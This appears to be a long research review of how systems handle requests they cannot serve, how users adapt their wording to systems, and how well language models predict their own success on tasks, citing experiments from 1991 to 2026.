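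If a system can't ensure that its suggestions both work and serve the user's aim, it is better to ensure that they work and let the user judge whether they serve the aim. Suppose 95% of checked suggestions work and 60% serve the aim, while 60% of unchecked ones work and 95% serve the aim. If the two properties are independent, 57% of suggestions do both in either case (0.95 × 0.60). But users can reject most of the unsuitable checked suggestions just by reading them. They can't tell which unchecked suggestions will fail until they try them, and after a second failure they may wrongly conclude that the system can't help at all.

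### Asking what the user meant

Sometimes the system could process several versions of a request but can't determine which one the user wants. It can then ask a clarifying question instead of choosing one. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on whether the user means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film.

That example comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), which tested whether ten models ask such questions. Of the 1,000 questions used, 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80%, when asked outright whether a question was ambiguous. When given the questions in the ordinary way, the models nearly always just answered, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

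Su and Cardie suggest that training discourages models from revealing doubt because it rewards answers that people find helpful, but they didn't test this. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Most of the models called many clear questions ambiguous too, so part of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity came from a tendency to say "ambiguous". In the ordinary setting, the models were also supposed to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are well behind current ones, but the newer models in Lin and colleagues' test also missed most of the ambiguous database questions on average, even after a warning.

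Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages improved their answers but made them even less likely to ask for clarification, apparently because the passages made ambiguous questions seem clear. This is a concern for retrieval systems, where a search may return a page about one *Annie* film without showing that there are others.

A system should decide whether to ask the user based on what is missing. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) includes a prompt that has the model choose between searching for more documents, asking the user, and reasoning for longer. This should prevent some pointless questions, such as asking the user for a due date that is in the lease. But the prompt has no option for requests that the system can't fulfil, such as a request for a reminder when the system has no scheduler.

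Asking users to rephrase has a similar weakness. According to *Talk to Right Specialists* (2025), systems that can't handle a question typically ask the user to rephrase it or add context, or pass it to a human expert. Rephrasing can help if the question was ambiguous or had a typing error. If the subject is outside the system's coverage, asking the user to rephrase invites futile attempts, as with the questions about salaries in the first section.

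The user must also be able to answer a clarifying question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) examines questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked about software tasks. A user can answer "What URL appears in the error message?" by reading the screen, but would have to diagnose the fault to answer "What internal error handling logic failed?" As the number of questions grew, success on the tasks leveled off and the share of answerable questions fell. A system should therefore ask only a few questions, about things the user can see or already knows.

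When neither a question nor a suggestion resolves the problem, the system should stop trying. Kim and colleagues recommend that a customer-service system respond to requests it doesn't support by stating its limits and suggesting alternatives. If the user persists, or if money or safety is at stake, it should transfer the conversation to a person with a summary of the request, so the user doesn't have to start again. In their experiment, they counted only the transfer as a success, so the results do not show whether users found the alternatives useful.

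## How a system's own wording and rejections change what users say

Users also change their wording when a system suggests nothing. If a phone assistant confirms every request with "Reminder set", its owner may start saying "set reminder" just from hearing the confirmation so often. This is imitation, in which users adopt the system's wording unprompted (older papers call it "modeling"). If the assistant fails on "don't let me forget the rent" but works on "set reminder rent", its owner may end up with the same phrase because the others failed. This is shaping, in which users change their wording because the system accepts some inputs and rejects others. Shaping requires some requests to fail, so a designer would prefer to rely on imitation if it were strong enough.

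### The inventory experiment

In *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, Zoltan-Ford (1991) measured both effects. Her participants were 48 adults from Baltimore businesses, including teachers, geologists, secretaries and musicians. They worked through 30 memos as if they were employees of an inventory department. One memo reported that all but one of the rust-colored ashtrays had broken, so the user had to correct the stock record. The participants thought a program was interpreting their English, but a hidden experimenter was translating each message into commands. Half of them typed, and the other half spoke into a microphone attached to "COMPUVOICE III", a box containing colored lights and lead weights.

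The program introduced itself at length and used one style of phrasing with each participant. Some people saw full sentences, such as "Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" Others saw terse phrases, such as "Enter, change or display product?" The program accepted any wording from half the participants but only its own style of phrasing from the rest, who weren't told about the restriction. When one restricted user asked it to "display amount of red ashtrays presently on hand", it replied that it didn't understand and repeated its terse question. The user then tried "display product", which the program accepted.

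About 90% of the restricted users' first attempts at a task matched the program's phrasing, compared with 35% of the unrestricted users' messages. The table shows the average number of matches in each set of ten tasks.

| Users | First ten tasks | Second ten | Last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, terse program | 8.17 | 9.67 | 9.67 |
| Restricted, conversational program | 6.50 | 9.00 | 9.50 |
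| Unrestricted, terse program | 4.42 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Unrestricted, conversational program | 2.17 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

Imitation alone therefore produced an exact match about half the time with the terse program and less than a fifth of the time with the conversational one. People imitated more than these figures suggest, because an exact match is a strict test. Their messages averaged 4.9 words with the conversational program and 3.1 with the terse one, close to the program's own averages of 5.1 and 2.9. They also adopted uncommon words such as "alter" and "retrieve" about as readily as common ones such as "change" and "display".

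Even unrestricted users included the program's verb in 78% of their messages. Many messages failed to match only because the user had added "please" or written "I would like to" instead of "I want to". A program that ignored such differences would have accepted many more of these messages without changing how users wrote. Terse phrasing was easier to adopt because it left fewer words to get wrong.

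Restricted users sent an average of 10.5 badly formed messages each while they learned. Those with the conversational program sent 2.8 times as many as those with the terse one, which works out to about 16 compared with 6. Both restricted and unrestricted users found the program easy to use and had better opinions of computers afterward, but only the unrestricted users became more satisfied. Some people in both groups said they had copied the program's words out of caution, because they were "afraid that it wouldn't work otherwise".

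Each error message also repeated the accepted words, so the experiment doesn't show what rejection does by itself. Zoltan-Ford advises designers to word a program's output consistently, keep it to short phrases of a verb and a noun, and write polite error messages that repeat what the program accepts.

### When users misread a rejection

In the inventory experiment, a person read or heard each message correctly, so every rejection was about wording. A real speech system also rejects requests it has recognized incorrectly. Hone and Baber ran two banking studies with real speech recognizers and found that users often couldn't tell why a request had failed.

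In the first study, 22 people operated a mock cash machine by reading out the options on its screen. Although everyone had already spoken each phrase at least three times to train the recognizer, 15 people said something the machine did not accept. Users added "pounds" to an amount three times and shortened "order statement" to "statement" twice. Five people used a valid phrase on the wrong screen, usually asking for cash when the only options were "service" and "quit". These two commands only moved users between screens, and people skipped them to ask for what they wanted next.

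The second study gave 30 people four tasks on a telephone banking system. Half heard a menu, such as "Say one of the following services; balance, statement, others", and half heard an open question, "Which service do you require?" Callers completed an average of 2.6 tasks with the menu and 1.1 with the open question, even though the menu version accepted only 10 words and phrases and the open version accepted 27. The recognizer performed about equally well in both. Menu callers used words the system didn't accept only twice, both times saying "other" instead of "others".

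With the open question, callers often drew the wrong conclusion from a rejection. In 35 cases, the recognizer failed on an acceptable request and the caller could try again. Callers repeated the request 17 times and reworded it 18 times. They reworded more often when a question allowed more answers. They did so in 15 of 21 cases when choosing a service, but in none of six when answering a yes-or-no question. In another 12 cases, callers who had named a valid service switched to naming a type of account after a rejection, apparently because they thought they had given the wrong kind of answer. An unexplained rejection can therefore lead users to abandon acceptable wording.

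Hone and Baber suggest that a spoken menu keeps people to the accepted words better than a displayed one, but the comparison is weak because their two studies also differed in equipment, tasks and screen-navigation commands. Spoken menus are also slow, and callers can remember only about four options at a time. A more explicit question can sometimes keep people to the accepted words too. Hone and Baber cite 1994 work by Kamm in which only 54.5% of people answered "Will you accept this call?" with a plain "yes" or "no". When asked to say "yes" or "no", 80.5% did.

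### Accepting more wordings reduces the pressure to change

Tomko and Rosenfeld (2004), in *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*, found that people can adapt quickly when a system rejects complicated speech. They told users to "speak simply" to an information service partly run by a hidden person. The service accepted plain requests and rejected conversational or complex ones, and every user adapted well enough to complete tasks.

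In *Shaping User Input in Speech Graffiti*, Tomko and Rosenfeld (2006) then tried to get a similar result while rejecting fewer requests. Speech Graffiti uses a standard format for spoken requests, in which a user looking for a movie might say "Theater is Showcase North Theater" and then "What is title?" The format makes recognition more reliable, but in an earlier study 6 of 23 people never learned it well enough to use it. The new version also accepted many ordinary questions and restated each one in the standard format. If someone asked what was showing at the Manor, the system could process the question and reply with "theater is Manor" so that the user might learn that wording.

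The restatements had no measurable effect. Users who heard them kept to the standard format in 63.8% of their requests, compared with 64.6% for users of the original version. Tomko and Rosenfeld concluded that the success of ordinary questions influenced people more than the restatements did. Everyone using the original version had received a tutorial, but some of those who heard restatements had not, so the averages could hide a small benefit. People may have imitated the format less than they imitated the inventory program because ignoring the restatements had no consequences and the format is odd English.

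### Can a restricted language serve as well as a free one?

Shaping would be easier to justify if people were no worse off with a restricted language once they had learned it. Mu and Sarkar (2019), in *Do We Need Natural Language?*, tested this with a game about rearranging colored blocks. The player types an instruction, and the program lists possible results, most likely first. The player scrolls to the intended one, and the program learns from the choice. The program starts with no knowledge of any language, so a player who uses words consistently soon has to scroll less.

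Eight players could type anything, while another eight could use only 11 words, including "add", "remove", "leftmost", "except" and four colors. The restricted players scrolled past an average of 7.6 results per instruction, compared with 12.9 for the unrestricted players, but with so few people this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The restricted players reported significantly less effort, 49 compared with 73 on a 100-point scale, and rated their own performance higher. Frustration was about the same in both groups.

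The most successful free player used consistent phrases such as "remove last red block" and averaged 4.1 results per instruction, better than the average restricted player. The least successful averaged 28.9, sometimes typed "move nothing", and referred to blocks both by color and by number. A restricted vocabulary may therefore mainly help people who would not have settled on a consistent one themselves.

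The 11 words also matched the operations the program could carry out, so restricted players learned from the list what the game allowed as well as how to ask for it. Free players had to discover the operations by trial and error. Some of the benefit may have come from knowing the operations rather than from the restriction. All 16 players were graduate students or recent graduates. Mu and Sarkar limit their conclusion to typed commands in a well-defined setting with a finite set of actions, so it would apply more readily to a reminder app than to a general chatbot.

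### How much wording matters to a language model

A language model accepts almost any wording, but its answer may depend on the wording chosen. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual and mathematical questions in several wordings with the same meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. For example, GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school math problems in their original wording and an average of 89.7% across all the wordings.

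Results on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, depending on the model and the test, the result with the original wording differed from the most common result across the wordings. These changes partly cancel out in the average. If rewording 100 questions turns 10 right answers into wrong ones and 8 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only two points, but 18 users get a different result.

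Rewording a question can also affect whether a model replies that it doesn't know. On one test of obscure facts, GPT-3.5's result changed on 21.8% of questions, although it was right on only 9.1% in the original wording and 6.8% by majority. Changes to or from a right answer can account for at most 15.9% of the questions (9.1 + 6.8), so on the rest the model must have switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none.

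Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording in earlier tests came from rigid scoring. They tried 12 versions of the instructions around each question, varying details such as how to format the answer. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 appeared to range from 25% to 90% when a program scored the answers by a fixed rule. When another language model judged whether each answer was correct, the standard deviation of accuracy across versions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

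Their results on individual questions are closer to those of Faghih and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. When people graded a sample of the answers, 27% of questions had different outcomes across the 12 versions. Wording seems to have little effect on a model's average score, but it can still affect whether a particular user gets a correct answer. Neither team tested anything newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and current models may be less sensitive to wording.

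When a request fails, the user may also have left out something the model needed. *Substance Beats Style* (2024) examined the prompts that beginning programming students wrote to get code from a model, and found that the information in a prompt mattered more than its wording. A student who used better technical terms without adding the missing detail would usually still have failed. In one of the exceptions, the prompt contained everything necessary but used "planet" both as an ordinary word and as part of a name in the code, and the model confused the two.

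### What chatbot users pick up

People seem to pick up a chatbot's words about as much as they pick up another person's. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analyzed 5,000 English conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with samples in seven other languages. It measured how much more likely one side was to use a common noun when the other side's last message contained it. The increase was 14 percentage points for users and 44 for the chatbot, compared with 10 to 13 in conversations between people. Some of this repetition comes from staying on the subject, since anyone who asks a follow-up question about a file will probably say "file" again. But both sides do this, so it doesn't easily explain why the chatbot's figure is three times the user's.

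The inventory program's phrasing never changed, so any convergence in wording had to come from the user. A chatbot does most of the adapting itself. If a user calls reminders "nudges," the chatbot will probably use that word too, so the user has little reason to learn another.

Chatbot users also quickly form habits in how they phrase requests. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analyzed about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 chatbot users from April 2023 to May 2024, separating what people asked for from how they phrased it. Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three sessions, but after about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing their requests. Users who wrote "please" in their first five sessions on average used it in 29% of their later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. Some of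 that difference would exist anyway because some people are habitually polite, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that chat logs can't establish causes.

The users did not converge on a common style, which they might have done if they were all discovering what works best. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people have little reason to improve their prompts when poor ones still get acceptable answers. Tomko and Rosenfeld found something similar when their movie service began accepting ordinary questions. But Zhu and colleagues analyzed only the first message of each session, so they would have missed anyone who learned to add details later in a conversation. Habits can also loosen, as they did for 246 users who began to vary their phrasing again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

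Over a longer period, people seem to have learned how much they can leave out. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations users had chosen to share. Among requests to perform a task, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Someone who once wrote "translate this to English" might now write "to English", or paste in some code with no instruction at all. Part of the drop reflects a larger share of follow-up messages in the 2025 sample, but the share also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. ChatGPT also gained many users in those two years, and the newcomers may write differently from the people who used it in 2023.

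These shorter prompts are a form of shaping by acceptance. ChatGPT users may have become terse because short prompts caused them no problems. Restricted users of the terse inventory program became terse because it rejected everything else, and only this kind of terseness makes a request easier for the system to interpret.

### Whether practice improves results

Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the difference was about four percentage points after controlling for task, model, type of use and country. Claude itself classified each conversation as successful or not, based on the transcript. People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, so long-term users could have a higher success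 rate even if nobody had learned anything.

An experiment with image generators gives better evidence that users adapt. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) compared people using DALL-E 2 with people using its more capable successor, DALL-E 3. Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the total improvement. The other half came from people changing their prompts after seeing what the newer model could do, and this held at all skill levels. Users can see immediately how far an image is from what they wanted. They may learn less from text, because a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph is not immediately obvious.

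Direct teaching can change how people write prompts, but it is harder to show that it improves the results they get. *Prompt Coach* (2026) describes a tutoring program for professional software developers. Their prompts averaged 63 points before an hour with the tutor and 72 afterward. The initial scores barely correlated with years of programming experience. A language model scored the prompts using the same setup as the tutor, so the developers may partly have learned to satisfy that evaluator. The scores also rate only the prompts, not the code generated from them.

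### Should the user or the system adapt?

Making users adapt makes the most sense when they perform the same few tasks often. After the first ten memos, restricted users of the terse inventory program matched its phrasing on nearly 97% of first attempts. A few failed messages at the start would matter little to someone who checks stock every day, but someone who phones a bank twice a year would go through them again on each call. A small fixed language also lets ordinary code check exactly what a request means, which matters when the system is about to move money.

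Some people, however, never learn wording a system can interpret, and learning it is harder for some than for others. Nielsen's *The Articulation Barrier* (2023) argued that about half the population of rich countries can't write well enough to use ChatGPT effectively. The figure is a guess based on international reading tests, because he could find no comparable studies of writing. He favored interfaces that also show options as buttons. If a two-word fragment is now often enough, people may need less writing skill than he feared, but they still have to know what to ask for.

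The system can instead reword the user's request. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) had one language model rewrite users' prompts before a chatbot answered them, and the answers were consistently better. The paper argues for this on grounds of fairness, because most chatbot users are not specialists and tools for improving prompts mainly serve professionals. A rewriter can correct the phrasing and make a vague aim more explicit, but it can't supply a fact that only the user has. If it guesses, the user may never see the guess.

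It therefore makes sense for the system to handle differences in wording and for the user to supply missing information. If someone types "rent tmrw", a model with a scheduler can work out that they want a reminder, so they don't need to learn to type "set reminder". But the model can't work out whether they want it at breakfast or just before the bank closes. Rejecting the message would leave the user guessing what was wrong with it, and silently choosing 9 a.m. would teach them that the time doesn't matter. A reply such as "Reminder set for 9 a.m. tomorrow: pay rent" accepts the request, states the assumed time, and gives the user a phrase to imitate next time.

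## How well models predict whether they will succeed

Someone who needs an app's payment page repaired can wait for a model to do it, do it by hand or hire somebody, and the choice depends on how likely the model is to succeed. Models will give an estimate when asked. Researchers check these estimates for overconfidence and use AUROC to measure how well they rank tasks the model completes above tasks it fails, with guessing scoring 0.5.

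Early work tested models on quiz questions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(IK), the "probability that I know", for a model's chance of answering a question correctly. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at judging their own answers and predicting where their competence ended. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) extended the measure to P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". Naming the capital of France takes one act of recall, but fixing a bug takes a series of edits, commands and tests, any of which can go wrong.

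### Estimates for 1,140 Python tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran three experiments on programming. The first used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve it, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. In the prompt, they warned that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". Separately, they had the model attempt the task. They turned off reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise solve the task in hidden text before giving its number, and the number would no longer be a prediction.

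Every model was overconfident. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure, so more capable models were not reliably better at predicting their own success, although the 2022 results might have suggested otherwise. Most models in the experiment were better than chance at ranking their successes above their failures. Despite the trend in their family, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

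Asking for a percentage may cause some of the overconfidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on cases where it should have been uncertain. It wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to pick a number. Tests that don't rely on what models report also show more progress. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* found increasingly strong evidence that leading models introduced since early 2024 can use their confidence to choose well.

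Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models both tended to overestimate how well they would do at trivia, at forecasting football games and Academy Awards, and at identifying drawings. Barkan and colleagues didn't compare models with human programmers, so their results don't show whether a programmer's estimate would have been any better.

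### Nine contracts

The second experiment tested whether a model's estimates lead it to good decisions. The model plays a software contractor who is offered nine Python tasks, one at a time. If it accepts a task, it earns $1 if its code passes the tests and loses $1 if the code fails. Declining costs nothing. Earlier offers, submissions and results stay in the conversation, so the model can learn from them.

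If the chance of success is *p*, accepting a contract earns *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues arranged the offers so that the model could do half the tasks. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept exactly those, for an average of $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over nine. Accepting everything, declining everything and accepting half the contracts at random all earn nothing on average. The average profit per contract is half the difference between the share of feasible tasks the model accepts and the share of infeasible ones it accepts. For example, a model that accepts 80% of feasible tasks and 40% of infeasible ones earns 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = $0.20 per contract.

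A model can apply the rule "accept if *p* is above 0.5" correctly and still earn nothing. Suppose it estimates 0.9 for every task it can do and 0.7 for every task it can't. It would accept every task, and its estimates would imply an average profit of $0.60 per contract, but its actual average would be zero. If every estimate were 0.3 lower, it would accept only the tasks it can do and earn an average of $0.50 per contract, the maximum possible. Its AUROC would be a perfect 1.0 in both cases.

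In the experiment, GPT-4.1 barely lowered its estimates over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half from the fifth onward, and its profit rose, although its AUROC did not improve. It had some ability from the start to tell which tasks it would complete, but benefited only when it accepted fewer contracts. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and AUROC fell in several smaller models. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted success on more than half the contracts at the end.

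Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its estimates did, which suggests that it required a probability well above 0.5. To check this, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by its profit so far and looked for the cutoff that best separated acceptances from refusals. Nearly all decisions fell on the right side of such a cutoff. At the cutoff *p*, a rational contractor is indifferent between accepting and declining, so the value *u* that it places on having *w* dollars must satisfy:

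*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

For example, a model with no profit yet might accept a task only when it estimates its chance of success at above 0.75. If *u*, the value it places on its profit, is 0 for $0 and 1 for $1, then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) = −3. Losing a dollar is three times as bad for this model as winning one is good. Barkan and colleagues solved the equation for every level of profit and found that all the models preferred more money to less and were averse to risk. They conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, which were too high.

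The prompt may account for part of that result, because it instructed models to decline any contract on which they were "not confident", which would make a model look averse to risk. Each model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision in the same reply, so the decision may have followed the written number rather than any underlying confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides separate evidence that internal confidence does influence such choices, in a simpler setting where a model either answers a question or abstains.

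Models' decisions seem less sensible when they don't have to state an estimate first. *Nudgeability* (2026) let reasoning models either answer a problem themselves or hand it to a tool. In 17 of 18 experiments with open models, they handed over a larger share of the problems they would have failed alone than of those they would have solved, but the median difference was only 5.6 percentage points. Even when the tool was free and always right, they answered between 19% and 96% of the problems themselves, depending mainly on the kind of task.

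The contracts were also easier to judge than ordinary work would be. To get an even split of successes and failures, Barkan and colleagues drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed (with some substitutions for two models released later). They left out the other 676 tasks, which some models had solved and others had failed. A contractor could therefore have earned the full $0.50 just by identifying which tasks are hard for language models in general.

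### Estimates made during the work

The third experiment tested whether a model's estimates of its chance of success improve as it works on a bug and learns more about it. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that each require a model to fix an issue in an existing codebase. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

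All the Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. The AUROC of the final estimate was significantly higher than that of the first for only four of the ten, including GPT-4o. Reasoning models did no better than the others. This surprised Barkan and colleagues, who had expected training in reasoning to make models more likely to detect and correct their errors.

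The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the tasks and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would solve than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups. But it kept rising on the tasks they would fail, and the gap closed. A user could therefore have got a more useful estimate by asking after ten tool calls than after fifty. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the finished work.

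One possible cause of the late climb is that models treat apparent progress as real. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models acting in simulated physical environments. After reporting progress, all eight became more confident when their forecast of the outcome stayed the same. False reports also raised confidence in all eight, but by less.

Kaddour and colleagues found instead that confidence fell as the work progressed. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, and had separate copies of the same model estimate its chance of success before, during and after the work. The copy making the first estimate could read the code but not run or change it. At the quarter, half and three-quarter points, another copy read the record so far. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending too low, since the model solved 27% of the tasks. The drop did not predict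 failure, as it averaged 46 points on tasks the model went on to solve and 38 on those it failed. The copies were judging a record of another copy's work and had been prompted to look for signs of confusion, which may explain why their confidence fell while that of Barkan and colleagues' models rose.

Nor did seeing the finished code help. The table compares estimates from before the work with estimates from copies that reviewed the result.

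| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

AUROC dropped in all three cases, although with only 100 tasks none of the drops is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem was. On one task, the first copy estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. The reviewer, shown code with a name filled in, judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the code failed.

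Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs lowered its estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, they fell by 11 points on working code and 12 on faulty code, so subtracting a constant from its original estimates would have had about the same effect. For the other two models, they fell further on faulty code, which would be an improvement in judgement, but those differences could be due to chance.

On research tasks, confidence scores predicted success much better at the last step than earlier. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard questions by searching the web, with a confidence score at every step. The average AUROC was no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 at 90% of the way, then rose to 0.85 at the last step.

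Li and colleagues attribute the jump to changes of direction. In one example, the model had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches as it tried different combinations of the clues. The fifth step found the right man, and confidence rose to 85% and then 95%. The early scores did little to predict the outcome because they were about searches the model later abandoned. On the hardest set of web questions, 87% of attempts included at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 changes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that judging whether each step is correct can't replace a forecast of the outcome, because a long task has many valid routes.

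The last step of a search may also be easier to judge than the last step of a programming task. A searcher can check whether a page names a headmaster who fits every clue, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had to judge code they couldn't run. For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the model finish and starting again if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than interrupting it partway. This gives the user a useful warning, but only after the whole attempt is finished.

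### Newer models

Tests from the second half of 2026 also found that models' estimates were too high and their ability to rank tasks was modest. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their chance of completing command-line tasks, such as configuring a service or repairing a program. The large model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. Tmax-9B, a small model trained for such work, was off by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, the general model it is based on, by 38 and 41.

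The models predicted less success on harder tasks. Tmax-9B solved 55% of the first set and 32% of the second, harder set, a drop of about 24 points. Its overconfidence grew by only two points, so its average prediction must have fallen by about 22. On average, it overestimated its success on both sets.

Suvarna and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at every task, so each prediction can be compared with a measured success rate. On a task involving logins over a network connection, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance and succeeded in one of 32 attempts.

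GLM-5.2's six failures on the first task also show why no forecast can reach a perfect AUROC when the same model sometimes solves a task and sometimes doesn't. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) separates the chance that one particular response is right from a model's expected accuracy on a question, and only the second is available in advance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and a 40% chance of solving each of another 50, and predicts exactly that. It will solve about 40 of the first group and 20 of the second. Among the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher estimate in 1,200 and the two are tied in 1,000, which gives an AUROC of (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. A model that estimates its chances perfectly can therefore have an AUROC of about 0.7, but this variation between attempts doesn't explain high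 overconfidence.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model made the list in August 2026, estimated its chance on each conjecture, and then worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded 13 that had already been solved or were badly stated. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found only nine.

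The AUROC was 0.71. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it gave itself at least a 75% chance of settling, and five of the other 70. Someone with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with those 17. But on Barkan and colleagues' contract terms, the model would have taken on all 87, expecting to make about $20, and would have lost $69. Its confidence often rested on reducing a conjecture to a simpler problem that it then couldn't solve. It reduced the one conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it failed to prove.

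Proving or disproving nine open conjectures within three weeks is remarkable, but the forecast of 54 was still very bad. The selection of problems probably made it look worse, because a model that picks problems it thinks it can solve will pick many whose difficulty it has underestimated. It might be less overconfident on problems that somebody else chose. Several of the solutions also share arguments, which makes an AUROC based on nine successes even less precise. These figures may not apply to the stronger models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

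### What a probe can read before the model answers

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may contain information about its chances that its stated estimate leaves out. To find out, researchers use a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the activations into a single score. Kadavath and colleagues had tried something similar on older models without releasing the code. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built theirs as follows:

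1. They gave a model thousands of trivia questions and recorded its activations at the last word of each question, before it had produced any of its answer.
2. They let it answer and marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line from the second average to the first.
4. For a new question, the score is the position of its activations along that line, measured from the midpoint.

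Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose the average is (4, 5) for right answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The line runs in the direction (3, 4), which has length 5, and its midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activations (3, 4) lies (0.5, 1) from the midpoint, so it scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.1, on the "right" side. A question with activations (2, 1) scores (−0.5 × 3 − 2 × 4) / 5 = −1.9, on the "wrong" side. We can calculate an AUROC from these scores because they rank the questions, but we can't measure overconfidence because they aren't probabilities.

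The table gives the AUROC for the largest of the six models tested, Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is for an outside predictor that used only the question's text. The researchers trained both the probe and the outside predictor only on trivia.

| Questions | Model's stated confidence | Probe | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
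| Birth years of notable people | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| School math problems in words | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Excluding the school math problems, the probe predicted success better than stated confidence did in 29 of 30 comparisons across the six models. The exception is the arithmetic result in the table. On several sets, stated confidence in some of the smaller models had an AUROC of 0.50, which is what a model would get by giving the same number every time. When a model answered "I don't know" without being told that it could, the question usually had a very low probe score, so this answer seems to reflect something like confidence.

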